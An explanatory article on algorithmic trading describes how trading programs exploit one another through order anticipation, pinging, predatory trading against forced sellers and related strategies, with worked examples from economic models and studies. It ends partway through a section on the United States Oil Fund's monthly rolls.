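# Algorithmic trading as a record of algorithms exploiting other algorithms

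## How trading programs meet in a market

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to buy and sell shares, futures, currencies and other assets. The program sets the time, price or size of each order under rules its owner supplies. Banks, funds and specialist firms have traded this way for decades. As more of them did so, their programs traded more with one another. This let firms make money in a new way, by predicting what another firm's program would do next, or inducing it to do something costly, and trading accordingly. Regulators, courts and economists have documented the results for about twenty years.

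Trading programs arrived quickly at the New York Stock Exchange. In January 2005, people on a trading floor still handled most of its business, and a small order that could trade at once took 10.1 seconds on average. By October 2009, three years after the exchange began to offer fully automated access to its quotes, such an order took 0.7 seconds. Over the same period, daily trades in the shares it lists rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million, and the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268. These figures come from SEC (2010), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, asked for public comment on how trading had changed.

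Lim, Singh and Stobo (2025), in *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets*, a technical note published by the International Monetary Fund, estimate that programs accounted for 30% or more of the value traded in public equities across the world's regions as of December 2024, with the United States in the lead. India's National Stock Exchange put the share at 57% of trades in its cash equity market in April 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Algos Have Rewritten the Script for Trading in India*. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) repeats an estimate of 92% of United States stock volume in 2019. Different definitions probably explain much of the spread. The Indian series in Lim and colleagues, for instance, includes orders for which a program only chose the exchange.

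### The limit order book

Programs meet in the limit order book, the exchange's list of waiting offers to buy and sell. Each offer is called a quote, and is either a bid to buy or an ask to sell. The exchange fills the highest bid and the lowest ask first, and among quotes at the same price it fills the earliest first. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) calls this rule price-time priority. The gap between the best bid and the best ask is the spread.

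Suppose the order book for a stock has three price levels on each side, and a firm sends an order to buy 600 shares at no more than $10.02.

| Price | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| $10.03 | 500 for sale | 500 for sale |
| $10.02 | 300 for sale | 100 wanted |
| $10.01 | 200 for sale | none |
| $10.00 | 400 wanted | 400 wanted |
| $9.99 | 300 wanted | 300 wanted |
| $9.98 | 600 wanted | 600 wanted |

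The exchange matches the order with the cheapest ask first, so the firm gets 200 shares at $10.01 and then 300 at $10.02. Nobody else will sell within its limit, so the last 100 shares join the book as a bid. The best bid rises from $10.00 to $10.02 and the best ask from $10.01 to $10.03. The firm paid $10.016 a share on average, because trades happen at the price of the waiting quote and each deeper level costs more. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) illustrates this with a similar order for Microsoft shares.

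The two-cent rise is the order's price impact, the change in price that a trade or order causes. Its size depends on liquidity, which is how much one can trade quickly without moving the price much. If 50,000 shares had been waiting at $10.01, the same order would not have moved the price.

Many exchanges sell a data feed that lists the best quotes and those behind them, so a subscriber can watch the queues grow and shrink at every price in the book. The owner of a quote can cancel it at any moment before it trades.

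### Market makers, execution algorithms and high-frequency traders

A market maker quotes both a bid and an ask and earns the spread between them. In the book above, before the big order, a market maker who bought 100 shares at $10.00 and sold them at $10.01 would have earned a dollar. Many exchanges also pay a small rebate for each waiting quote that trades. Market makers risk losing money to traders with better information. If news lifts the value of the share to $10.05 while the market maker still has 200 shares for sale at $10.01, whoever buys them gains $8 at the market maker's expense. The market maker must then buy and resell 800 shares at a one-cent spread to earn that back. Since the 1980s, economists have explained the spread partly as payment for this risk. High-frequency firms had taken over market making on most trading venues by the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market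 Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of how trading rules have changed.

A pension fund or other large investor may want 72,000 shares, while the asks in the example total 1,000. If large investors reveal how much they want, the SEC noted, "market prices are likely to run away from them". Brokers on the old trading floor therefore fed a large order into the market in pieces without telling anyone the total. An execution algorithm does the same, splitting one large order into many small ones to hide it and limit its cost.

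The simplest version buys at a constant rate. To buy 72,000 shares over six hours, the program buys 200 every minute, and the fund pays close to the average price over the day (traders call this target the time-weighted average price, or TWAP). Another common version aims at the volume-weighted average price, or VWAP, by buying a fixed fraction of whatever is trading. *Optimal Signal Extraction from Order Flow* (2025) writes this as *Q* = *η* × *V*, where *V* is the volume traded and *η* is the chosen participation rate. At a rate of 10%, the program buys 500 shares in a minute when 5,000 change hands and 50 in a minute when 500 do. Both schedules keep the fund's impact in any one minute small, but they also make its buying follow a regular pattern.

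High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade very quickly for the firm's own account. The term has no settled definition, and the SEC declined to supply one. It instead listed the traits usually associated with these firms: very fast programs, servers placed beside the exchange's own computers, very short holding periods, many orders cancelled shortly after submission, and few or no unhedged positions held overnight. Estimates at the time typically put their share of US equity volume at half or more. High-frequency trading is a way of operating, and one firm may run several strategies at once. Some strategies supply the quotes that a fund's execution algorithm trades against, while others search for the fund's order.

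### Why one program can exploit another

Trading programs are exploitable because they follow rules, they repeat themselves, and their orders and trades are visible to others. A human broker with 72,000 shares to buy might be just as keen to hide the order, but would be unlikely to buy 200 shares at the start of every minute until the close, as a program might.

Cryptocurrency markets show this repetition on a large scale. Kim and Hansen (2026), in *The Quarter-Hour Effect*, studied trades from January 2021 to October 2024 in six contracts on the exchange Binance that follow the prices of Bitcoin, Ether and other coins. Trading came in bursts at the start of every minute, with larger bursts every five minutes, every quarter of an hour and on the hour. The first ten seconds of each quarter-hour had about 26% more trades and 32% more dollar volume than the first ten seconds of an ordinary minute.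 To test whether programs were responsible, Kim and Hansen looked at trade sizes, because people tend to trade in round numbers and programs mostly have no reason to. The share of round-sized trades fell during these bursts, most of all on the hour.

This evidence is indirect, and the drop is modest, at 0.2 standard deviations on the hour for Bitcoin trades whose size ended in at least two zeros. Kim and Hansen concede that forced liquidations or large institutional orders could also make trade sizes less round, but they find it hard to see why such events would match the importance of the clock mark so closely. Their more important result is that the bursts carry information. On data not used to fit their model, they could forecast part of the price change in the first ten seconds after a quarter-hour mark. The balance of buying and selling in those seconds also helped to predict returns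 over the next four to twelve hours. A trader would start from a forecast like this, but it makes money only if the gains exceed fees and the spread.

Programs can also forecast prices from the order book itself. *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (2015) uses the difference in length between the queues at the best bid and the best ask to predict the next price move. In the example above, 400 shares wanted against 200 for sale would suggest a rise.

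Exploitation is profiting from a model of how another trader's program behaves, at that trader's expense. In game theory, a best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what the other player will do. To find one, the exploiter estimates the other program's rule, *r*, and picks the orders *a* that maximize the expected value of *profit*(*a*, *r*). If the estimate of *r* is wrong, the exploiter may well lose money. Many trades between programs leave both sides better off, so they aren't exploitation. The SEC gave the example of a firm that buys from a market maker to profit from a price difference between two markets. The market maker earns its spread, and the buyer earns the difference.

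Rock-paper-scissors gives a simple example of play that cannot be exploited. A player who chooses each option at random with probability one third breaks even on average against everybody, including an opponent who knows the method. But that player also makes no average profit against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. The best response to that person is always paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average profit of 25 cents a round if each round is played for a dollar. However, someone who always plays paper loses every round to an opponent who notices and plays scissors.

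No random strategy is quite as safe in trading. A fund can vary the times and sizes of its orders to make them harder to predict, and Kim and Hansen suggest that traders who work to a schedule randomise around it for this reason. But the fund still has to buy 72,000 shares. If a rival works that out and makes the fund pay one cent more per share, the fund pays an extra $720. The further the fund strays from its schedule to avoid this, the less sure it can be of getting the average price it was aiming for.

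The rival's program also follows a rule that others can exploit. If it always buys two seconds before the fund's order is due, its purchases appear in the same public record, and a third firm can learn to buy three seconds before. If the fund stops buying sooner than expected, the rival is left holding shares that it bought only to resell. A program that trades on the length of the queues in the order book is vulnerable too. It relies on information in other people's quotes, so a trader can fool it with insincere quotes, which would not fool a program that ignored the book.

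A trader with a good model of another program can exploit it in several ways. The trader can detect the program's large orders from lawful signals and trade ahead of them, which is called order anticipation. If the program's owner is short of cash and must sell, a rival can sell too, driving the price down further, and then buy back at the lower price. Economists call this predatory trading. Against a market maker, the usual method is to take a stale quote, one its program has not yet updated after news, before the cancellation arrives. In each of these cases the other program does what it would have done anyway, but traders can also change what it does. In spoofing, they place orders they intend to cancel, so that the program misreads supply or demand. In momentum ignition, they start a price move that the program and others like it will extend.

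### How the regulator sorted the strategies in 2010

The SEC's January 2010 document was a concept release, in which a regulator describes a subject and asks questions before proposing any rule. The agency said it had reached no final conclusions. Its account of high-frequency trading dealt with proprietary firms, which trade with their own money, and sorted their strategies into four broad groups.

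Passive market making is the business described above, done at high speed. The SEC observed that a firm quoting at many prices at once may cancel 90% or more of its orders, often within a second of placing them. Arbitrage means trading on price gaps between related products, for example buying a fund that holds a basket of shares while selling the shares themselves. Structural strategies exploit weak points in the market or in particular participants. One of the SEC's examples is a firm that uses faster data to find traders still offering stale prices. The SEC also described a more devious strategy, which exploits dealers that promise to match the best price quoted anywhere in the country. A firm could place one small order that sets a new best price, then trade against those dealers at that price in the opposite direction.

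The fourth group, directional strategies, are short-term bets that a price will rise or fall. The SEC thought many of these were beneficial, since a firm that buys a share when it dips below its real value helps to correct the price. But it also singled out two strategies in this group, order anticipation and momentum ignition, which it said "may present serious problems in today's market structure". The release had no heading for predatory trading or spoofing, although it described momentum ignition as traders trying to "spoof" other traders' algorithms into buying or selling more aggressively.

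The SEC considered many of the strategies old but the technology for carrying them out new. It asked the public whether traders should have to leave an order in place for a minimum time, perhaps one second, before cancelling it, and whether to restrict "pinging", or sending out orders to discover hidden ones. It also asked whether fast tools had made order anticipation easier, or harder because large investors now had them too.

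## Detecting large orders and trading ahead of them

In order anticipation, one of the two strategies the SEC singled out in 2010, a firm that detects a large buyer buys first, waits for the price to rise, and may then sell its shares to that buyer. The SEC noted that the firm can also treat the large order as a free option, because if the price falls, the firm can still sell to the large buyer and probably won't lose much.

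The SEC's definition covers only firms that find the order without breaching a duty, misappropriating information or committing other misconduct. Front running is the unlawful version, and regulators were already prosecuting it. A broker who buys 5,000 shares for itself before filling a client's order for 72,000 is front running. The client may lose just as much when a firm infers the order from public trades and buys 5,000 shares first, but that is not front running. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart. *Back-Running* (Yang and Zhu, 2020) cites work by Di Maggio and colleagues, who found evidence that brokers sometimes leak word of well-informed orders to their best clients, who then profit by trading in the same direction.

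The SEC also offered a test for telling order anticipation from an ordinary search for somebody to trade with. An investor who wants to buy a million shares looks for large sellers, and when it finds one, both sides get the trade they wanted. An anticipator is largely indifferent to whether the large trader is buying or selling, and trades in the same direction. This test doesn't rule out market makers, who also deal with both buyers and sellers. Their first trade distinguishes them, because a market maker who meets a large buyer sells to it, while an anticipator buys first and sells later. Applying either criterion requires knowing who was behind each trade, which public data feeds don't show.

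### How firms find a large order

Trading at regular intervals is the easiest signal to spot. On July 19, 2012, Coca-Cola's share price followed a sawtooth pattern for much of the day, with lows around the start of each hour and peaks around the half-hour. IBM, McDonald's and Apple showed the same pattern. Sağlam (2020), in *Order anticipation around predictable trades*, suggests that an execution algorithm trading on a schedule may have caused it. He points out that one of the later lows in Coca-Cola came a few minutes early, at $76.75, which would make sense if other traders had learned the pattern and begun selling ahead of it.

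Most patterns are fainter. In *Are high-frequency traders anticipating the order flow?* (2016), Aquilina and Ysusi, economists at the UK's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, measured when in each second traders sent orders that could trade immediately. If the timing were random, each millisecond would have 0.1% of them. Instead, orders bunched just after the second began, and those from high-frequency firms bunched slightly earlier than those from slower firms. More recently, Kim and Hansen found pulses in cryptocurrency trading at quarter-hour marks, another case of programs following the clock.

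A fund can hide its size as well as its timing. Many exchanges accept orders that show, say, 200 shares and keep 20,000 in reserve, and some private trading venues, called dark pools, show no quotes. Firms usually search for such orders by pinging. A firm sends a small sell order, and if it trades where no bid was visible, the firm has found a hidden buyer. Mavroudis (2019), in *Market Manipulation as a Security Problem*, notes that pinging works especially well on exchanges that confirm a trade to the buyer and seller immediately but update everyone else at intervals, because the firm learns of the hidden buyer before the rest of the market.

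Mavroudis also describes how a firm can exploit an order that must be filled on two exchanges. A broker wants 100,000 shares and sees 60,000 for sale on one exchange and 40,000 on another at the same price. It sends the whole order to the first exchange, which fills 60,000 and forwards the rest to the second, as US rules on getting the best price require. A fast trader has already placed a small sell order on the first exchange to detect large buyers. When that order fills, the trader buys the 40,000 shares on the second exchange and offers them at a higher price before the rest of the broker's order arrives. If the price is one cent higher per share, the trader would make $400.

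A slower version detects the large order from its pattern of purchases and needs no race between exchanges. The fund in the previous section uses a program that buys 200 shares a minute for six hours. After the first hour it has made 60 equal purchases, and a rival's software flags the pattern. The rival can't see that 60,000 shares remain, but it can reasonably bet that the buying will continue. Suppose 5,000 shares are for sale at $10.01 and the next ask is $10.04. The rival buys all 5,000 and offers them at $10.03. The fund's program keeps to its schedule and buys them over the next 25 minutes. The rival makes $100 before fees, and the fund pays $100 more than it would have at $10.01.

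The plan fails if other sellers quickly refill the queue at $10.01. The fund then buys from them, and the rival may have to sell at the bid of $10.00 and lose $50. With these figures, the rival needs to succeed more than one time in three to make money. If it can still sell to the fund at $10.01, it breaks even, which is the free option the SEC described.

### Small orders as experiments

The rival in the example would do much better if it knew beforehand whether sellers would refill the queue. Clark-Joseph's *Exploratory Trading* (2012) argues that some high-frequency firms pay to find out. He studied the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, using records from the US futures regulator that identify the account behind every message. Demand in this market was easy to forecast. After an order bought at the ask, the next order to trade immediately was also a purchase about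 75% of the time. However, buying usually moved the price too little for a firm to profit by trading ahead of every predicted purchase.

His model shows why a firm might place an order that it expects to lose money. Let *v* be the chance that a burst of buying or selling is coming, and *u* the chance that the queue won't refill. If both happen, the price moves by one tick, the smallest step allowed. Trading costs *α* ticks per contract, and the firm can trade up to *N* contracts. If the firm sees buying coming but doesn't know whether the queue will refill, it expects to make *u* − *α* per contract, which is a loss whenever *u* is smaller than *α*. If it first buys a single contract and watches the queue, it can trade the full *N* only when that will be profitable. Its expected profit is *N* × *v* × *u* × (1 − *α*) − *α*.

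Suppose the firm can trade 100 contracts, with *v* = 0.5, *u* = 0.3 and *α* = 0.6. Trading without the test would lose 0.3 ticks per contract on average. With the test, the firm expects to gain 100 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 5.4 ticks, or $67.50 at the E-mini's $12.50 per tick.

Other traders see the test order too, but they learn less from it. If a queue shrinks after somebody buys, news may have prompted both the purchase and the cancellations, but the firm that bought one contract as a test knows that news didn't prompt its order.

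Clark-Joseph's data cover September 17 to November 1, 2010. He classed 30 of the 41,778 accounts as high-frequency traders, and these 30 took part in 46.7% of the volume. Eight of them made money overall on the orders they sent to trade against waiting quotes, and did better than ordinary traders at the same time of day, but all eight lost money on the smallest of these orders. Orders of 20 contracts or fewer made up about 61% of these orders but under 5% of the volume, and each firm lost roughly $7,150 a day on them, about 7% of its daily profit. The smallest orders also lost money when they made a firm's long or short position larger, so the firms weren't simply using them to trim their positions.

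Clark-Joseph then tested whether the change in the queue after a firm's small order helped to explain its profits on later, larger orders. It did, and it explained little or none of other traders' profits, as the model predicts. The improvement was statistically clear but came to less than a cent per contract, compared with the $7.65 per contract that the eight firms' orders earned on average before costs. He had deliberately used a crude measure that recorded only the direction of the change in the queue, so the true value of the information could be much larger. His test is good evidence that these firms learned something from their small orders, but weaker evidence that most of their profits came from doing so.

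### Why a fund should randomise

Yang and Zhu model how much a fund should disguise its orders when it competes with traders they call back-runners, who have no information of their own and learn from orders that have already traded.

In the simplest version, a share is worth *p* + *f*, where everybody knows *p* but only the fund knows *f*. In the first of two trading rounds, the fund orders *x* shares, and noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value, add random orders. A market maker sees only the total and sets the price at its best estimate of the share's value. Each back-runner then receives a signal equal to *x* plus some error, and everyone trades again.

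Suppose the fund follows the fixed rule *x* = *βf*, with *β* at 100,000 shares per dollar. If the share is worth ten cents more than *p*, the fund orders 10,000 shares. A back-runner who knows the rule and sees the exact order can divide by *β* and learn that *f* is ten cents. In the second round, the fund must then compete for the remaining profit with everybody who worked this out.

The fund does better with the rule *x* = *βf* + *z*, where *z* is a random number with an average of zero. If *z* is 4,000, the fund orders 14,000 shares. A back-runner who didn't know about the noise would think the share was worth 14 cents more than *p*. One who knows that the fund randomises would guess lower, but can't tell how much of the order was noise. The fund knows, so it profits from the back-runners' mistakes in the second round.

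This is the same defence as in rock-paper-scissors. The fund will randomise only if every size of first order gives it the same expected profit over the two rounds. If one size were better, the fund would always choose it, and the back-runners could read its orders again. Yang and Zhu solve for the amount of randomness that satisfies this condition. Their formula implies that, when the back-runners see the order perfectly and noise trading is equal in both rounds, the random part accounts for about 8% of the variance of the fund's first order with one back-runner and 45% with ten.

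Randomising can be worthwhile even when the back-runners aren't very well informed. With ten of them, the fund should randomise unless the error in their signals is larger than roughly the amount of noise trading in the whole market, in which case a fixed rule is best. Yang and Zhu also found, unexpectedly, that when there are many back-runners, better signals can reduce their profits and raise the fund's. The fund responds to better signals by adding more noise, and every back-runner trades partly on that noise, which only the fund knows. With two back-runners, better signals help them and hurt the fund.

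Yang and Zhu also suggest a way to detect a large order without seeing any of it. In the US, many retail brokers send their customers' orders to trading firms in return for a fee. A firm that knows how retail customers traded can subtract their trades from total trading to estimate how institutions traded. Using the model, Yang and Zhu estimate that back-runners' profits are 0.05% to 0.3% of the value of retail trading, or billions of dollars a year. They warn that this estimate is an order of magnitude at best, because the model has only two rounds and takes noise trading as given.

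### What the trading records show

Sağlam measured how much investors pay for trading large orders predictably. He studied more than 20,000 such orders in liquid US shares, placed by 146 investors, mostly institutions, between January 2011 and March 2012. One broker executed them all with a VWAP algorithm, and the average order was worth about $1 million. He scored each order's predictability by how much its pieces varied in size, how much the time between them varied, and how closely the number of shares traded tracked the time elapsed. An order one standard deviation more predictable cost 1.6 to 1.8 basis points more (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The median cost was 2.7 basis points, so on a million-dollar order the extra predictability would add $160 to $180 to a typical cost of $270.

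This fits Yang and Zhu's advice, but it doesn't show who profited. Hirschey (2013), in *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?*, studied high-frequency firms' own trades on NASDAQ in 2009, where they accounted for 40% of volume. He ranked shares each second by how heavily these firms were buying or selling them at the quoted prices, and found that other investors tended to trade in the same direction afterward. The effect was stronger near the market open, on days of heavy or one-sided trading, and in shares with wide spreads. Bae (2015), in *Essays on Market Microstructure*, studied 36,164 large trades in Korean index futures over 66 days in 2009 and found that short-term traders consistently anticipated large traders' orders.

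Aquilina and Ysusi repeated Hirschey's test on 120 UK shares for the whole of 2013. Their data came from three exchanges with about 85% of on-exchange volume, and identified the firm behind every order, though not its clients. They compared 26 high-frequency firms with brokers and investors that did no fast trading for their own account. Again, slower firms went on buying what the fast firms had bought, and the price kept moving the fast firms' way for the next 30 seconds. They also looked at trades between a fast firm and a slower one. The fast firm had initiated about 4% of the ten preceding trades when the slower firm's trade was small or medium-sized, and about 8% when it was among the largest. Hirschey's effect was larger, perhaps because slower investors had learned to hide their orders by 2013, or because orders are easier to predict in the US.

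Aquilina and Ysusi also checked for the race between exchanges that Mavroudis describes. When a slower firm's orders reached two exchanges within three milliseconds of each other, fast firms cancelled, changed or placed orders in between, as an anticipator would, less than 6.5% of the time, which was no more often than at other moments. They suggest that the race is less profitable in the UK because the exchanges are all within a few miles of each other around London, and because UK brokers, unlike American ones, had no duty to follow the best price from one exchange to another. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the US, where the accusations began.

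News could explain much of the longer-term evidence. If a company raises its profit forecast, fast firms may buy within a millisecond and slower investors over the next half-minute. The trading record will then show fast firms buying first, even if they didn't anticipate the slower investors' orders. Aquilina and Ysusi accept that their data can't rule this out. Hirschey finds that the effect is strongest when other investors are impatient, which looks more like anticipation because impatient investors take less trouble to hide their orders. But one of his examples of such a time is the market open, when traders also react to overnight news.

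Records of whole institutional orders are more informative. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2019) compared three theories of how high-frequency firms respond to such orders. In the first, they make markets and trade against the institution throughout. In the second, called predatory trading, they trade alongside it from the start and get out just before it finishes. In the third, called back-running, they join in only after working out that a large order is under way. Swedish data on four institutions and ten high-frequency firms showed that the firms began by trading against the institution. If the order went on for long enough, some of them switched sides and traded with it. This happened more with orders that had a larger permanent effect on the price, as back-running predicts, because joining late is profitable only if the institution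 has information that the market lacks.

A single news item can't as easily explain a gradual switch during a long order, though the institution and the fast firms could both have been responding to information that emerged over the day. Yang and Zhu describe a Canadian study, Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), that avoids part of this problem. It found that while an institution's order was executing, high-frequency firms traded more in the same direction as the institution, relative to their trading in the opposite direction. After a new regulation made it more expensive to send electronic messages to Canadian exchanges, high-frequency trading fell, and so did institutions' trading costs. The new charge had no obvious effect on company news, but it could have discouraged several kinds of fast trading at once, so the drop in costs doesn't isolate the effect of trading ahead of large orders.

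Sağlam's study probably comes closest to isolating the effect of anticipation, because news gives a broker's algorithm no reason to use more uniform trade sizes. He also found that predictability added less to trading costs after events that made anticipation harder, including an SEC ban on letting traders reach exchanges without their broker's risk checks. But he inferred the anticipators from the costs and didn't observe them. In Clark-Joseph's data, neither faster reactions to public news nor routine buying ahead of predictable demand could account for what the eight firms earned.

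### Whether it is parasitic

The 2010 release quoted a 2003 textbook on market structure by Larry Harris, which calls order anticipators "parasitic traders". Harris argues that they profit only by preying on others, without making markets more liquid or prices more informative. The economist Joseph Stiglitz has gone further and likened the profits to theft. The argument is strongest when a fund has spent money on research. If rivals can infer its conclusions from its orders, they take part of the profit without paying for the research, and funds will do less of it.

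Aquilina and Ysusi think the harm depends on how soon the information would have come out anyway. Suppose a fund works out that a company's profits will beat expectations. If the company was going to announce them the next day, the research told the market almost nothing new, and society may be better off if such work pays less. If nobody else would have found out for months, discouraging the research is a loss. In Yang and Zhu's model, the effect on prices also depends on the conditions. When signals are perfect and the fund is randomising, extra back-runners make prices more accurate only if there is more noise trading in the second round than in the first.

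Gamper argues in a draft paper, *Is high frequency trading fair?* (2016), that order anticipation may be inefficient but generally isn't unfair. He does consider co-location, renting space for one's servers beside the exchange's, unfair. Defenders can also say that order anticipation is old. Van Kervel and Menkveld, whom Gamper quotes, suggest that it may have been easier when human brokers handled every order, since brokers saw what their clients were doing and regulators struggled to stop them trading on it.

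Being noticed can also help a large trader. Van Kervel, Kwan and Westerholm (2018) model two investors who each split their orders. If one wants to buy and the other to sell, each gradually recognises the other from the pattern of trades, and they can then trade larger amounts without moving the price. If both want to buy, the price rises quickly. A fund that hid its orders perfectly would avoid the second outcome but also miss the first. Some theorists argue that an investor with no private information can save money by announcing its trades. Sağlam looked for this effect among the uninformed orders in his sample and found that the predictable ones were no cheaper to execute.

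## Trading against someone who is forced to sell

A fund that suspects others of trading ahead of its order can slow down, randomise its trades or stop buying. But a hedge fund that bought bonds with borrowed money and can't meet its lender's demand for more collateral (a margin call) has to sell at any price. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) is the standard account in economics of how other traders respond. It defines predatory trading as trading that "induces and/or exploits the need of other investors to reduce their positions".

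An order anticipator has to infer that a large order exists and will continue, but a predator often knows both already. A bank that lent to a hedge fund may know the fund is in trouble, and many forced trades follow from a rule that others know. Some institutions must sell a bond once it defaults, and a stop-loss order sells automatically when the price falls to a set level. Predators also do more damage to the market than order anticipators do. When somebody sells in a hurry, the price usually dips, and hedge funds and trading desks with spare cash step in to buy. A predator sells first and buys later, so the seller loses some of its usual buyers.

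### A model of a forced sale

Brunnermeier and Pedersen divide the market into two groups. Strategic traders, such as hedge funds and banks' trading desks, are large enough to move the price. Long-term investors, such as pension funds and individuals, buy more only when the price falls, and don't try to profit from short-term swings. The asset will eventually be worth *µ* on average. Until then its price is

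*p* = *µ* − *λ* × (*S* − *X*),

where *S* is the total number of shares and *X* is the number the strategic traders hold. Every share they sell must go to a long-term investor, who wants a discount, so the price falls by *λ*. Each strategic trader can hold only a limited number of shares, because of its own risk rules or its lenders'. Without that limit, they would buy until the price reached *µ*. They also can't sell everything in an instant without paying a heavy penalty.

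In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example, there are 40 shares, *µ* is $140 and *λ* is $1. Two strategic traders hold eight shares each and may hold up to ten, so the price is 140 − (40 − 16) = $116. One of them gets into trouble and must sell all eight. If the other trader did nothing, the price would fall to $108, and the distressed trader would receive an average of $112 a share, or $896 in total.

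The other trader, the predator, does better by selling its own eight shares at the same time. The price falls to $100, and the distressed trader receives only $108 a share, or $864. The predator then buys ten shares, which lifts the price to $110. It has sold eight shares for $864 and bought ten for $1,050, a net cost of $186. If it had waited for the forced sale to end and then bought two shares, it would also have finished with ten, but at a cost of $218. It saves $32, the same amount the distressed trader lost. The long-term investors buy and sell at the same prices, so as a group they break even.

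The predator keeps selling even when the price is below $110, where it will settle, because the price will keep falling as long as the other trader is still selling. It sells its last share for about $101 and later buys it back for about $100.50. Economists call the extra drop, from $110 to $100, overshooting. Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguish this strategy from price manipulation because the predator profits from the price impact of the other trader's sales. If nobody were forced to sell, the predator would earn nothing by selling eight shares and buying them back.

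### More predators and more failures

With several predators, each wants to buy back before the others push the price up, so they all start buying while the distressed traders are still selling. When Brunnermeier and Pedersen split the same total holdings among more traders, a third of them in distress, the overshoot given by their formula falls from $3.33 with two predators to $0.83 with six and $0.26 with eighteen. Predators could avoid this competition by colluding to keep selling until the forced sales end. But even without collusion, and with any number of predators, a distressed trader gets less than it would from a secret sale if the predators start out near their limits. Their early selling pushes the price down before the distressed trader has sold most of its shares.

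The healthy traders prey on the distressed one only if they have little room left to buy. When one trader out of three fails, the other two prey only if they have already filled at least half of their limits. When one out of nine fails, the other eight must have filled at least seven-eighths. Below these thresholds, they compete for the distressed trader's shares, and the price rises from the start.

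Brunnermeier and Pedersen argue that traders won't keep enough cash in reserve to prevent predation, even though they could use it to buy such bargains. Idle cash earns nothing in ordinary times, so holding it pays only if crises sometimes make shares cheap. If every trader held enough to prevent crises, each would do better by investing more. In the model, with nine traders and a 10% chance that one of them fails, each invests about 99% of its limit.

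Predation can also spread. Suppose a trader must sell everything once its wealth falls to some floor. A forced sale lowers the price, which reduces the wealth of everyone else who holds the asset. The more traders fail, the more wealth each of the others needs to survive, because there are more forced sellers and fewer predators competing to buy back. Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe six traders, A to F. If D loses money elsewhere and has to sell, and everyone expects only D to fail, the others survive. If everyone expects A, B and C to fail too, those three start selling at once and do fail. But if E also has to sell because of a loss at the same time, A can't survive two failures, B can't survive three and C can't survive four, so A, B and C fail whatever anyone expects.

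Much of the evidence that firms exploit forced sellers is anecdotal. *Business Week* reported that Goldman Sachs and other firms sold the same assets as Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, when they knew it had to sell. Goldman admitted selling, but said it had acted honourably and had no confidential information. A bank selling because it was worried about its own losses would look much the same as one exploiting a forced seller. The official report on the 1987 stock market crash described something closer to exploitation of an algorithm. Many institutions followed portfolio insurance, a strategy with mechanical rules for selling as the market fell, and other firms sold in anticipation of those sales. Brunnermeier and Pedersen advise keeping such rules confidential and flexible.

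Evidence from index funds is more systematic. These funds have to buy a share when it joins the index they track, and since 1989 Standard & Poor's has announced changes to the S&P 500 a week ahead. Lynch and Mendenhall (1997) found that a share's price jumped on the announcement, kept rising until the share joined, and then fell part of the way back, which suggests that the price had overshot.

### Announcing the trade

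Admati and Pfleiderer (1991), in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, show that a trader with no private information typically has lower trading costs if it announces its order beforehand, which they call sunshine trading.

Announcing a large sale in advance can lower the seller's costs in two ways. First, it changes what other traders infer from the order. Buyers usually demand a discount from a large seller in case it knows something bad about the asset, and they can offer a better price if they believe it doesn't. Traders who don't announce then pay more, because their orders are now more likely to come from somebody with private information. Second, an announcement gives buyers time to arrive. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (2026) explains that this matters most when being in the market is expensive for them. If most of them would have been there anyway, an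 announcement attracts few new buyers and may even raise the seller's costs. The uninformed investors in Sağlam's study, who saved nothing by being predictable, hadn't announced their orders.

The first mechanism can't settle the matter in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, because the predators know that the seller is in trouble and prey on it anyway. The model also leaves out an important way that prices can recover in real markets. Each share sold in the model lowers the price until somebody buys it back, but in a limit order book, new bids may arrive within seconds of a large sale and the price may recover without anyone buying the shares back.

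*Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades* (Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues, 2015), the draft of an article published the next year, added this recovery. In its model, somebody must sell *Q* units in the second of three periods, and others can trade in all three. Part of the price impact is permanent, because the sale may carry information, and part is temporary. A fraction *θ* of the temporary part carries over from each period to the next. If *θ* is 0, the temporary part is gone by the next period, and if it is 1, it never fades, as in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model.

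Suppose the price starts at $100, the seller has 20 units to sell, the sale reveals nothing about the asset's value, and each unit sold lowers the price by five cents. Solving the model's equations gives the price the seller receives.

| Others who know of the sale | Price recovers fully by the next period | Price never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $99.00 | $99.00 |
| One trader | $99.33 | $98.67 |
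| Many competing traders | $99.67 | $99.00 |

When the price recovers quickly, a single trader sells 3⅓ units before the forced sale, buys 6⅔ from the seller, and sells the other 3⅓ afterward. This spreads some of the sale over three periods and reduces everyone's price impact. When the price never recovers, the trader sells 13⅓ units beforehand, and the seller has to trade at a still-depressed price. Bessembinder and colleagues find that a single trader helps an uninformed seller as long as *θ* is below about 0.76, and that competing traders help whenever *θ* is below 1.

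*Optimal Execution among N Traders with Transient Price Impact* (2025) describes a model in which a second trader preys on the seller if the permanent price impact is large, and supplies liquidity if it is small compared with the temporary impact. According to *A state-constrained differential game arising in optimal portfolio liquidation* (2013), Schöneborn and Schied found that other traders may buy from the seller and resell later if they have longer to trade than the seller.

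### The monthly trades of an oil fund

Bessembinder and colleagues tested the theory on the United States Oil Fund, which lets investors follow the price of oil by buying shares. The fund held oil futures, which are contracts for delivery in a particular month. Each month it had to sell the contracts that were about to expire and buy the next month's, which traders call rolling. It published the dates on its website, and anyone could estimate the amounts. By early 2009 the fund had more than $4.2 billion, and a trader told the *Wall Street Journal* that profiting from its rolls was "like taking candy from a baby".

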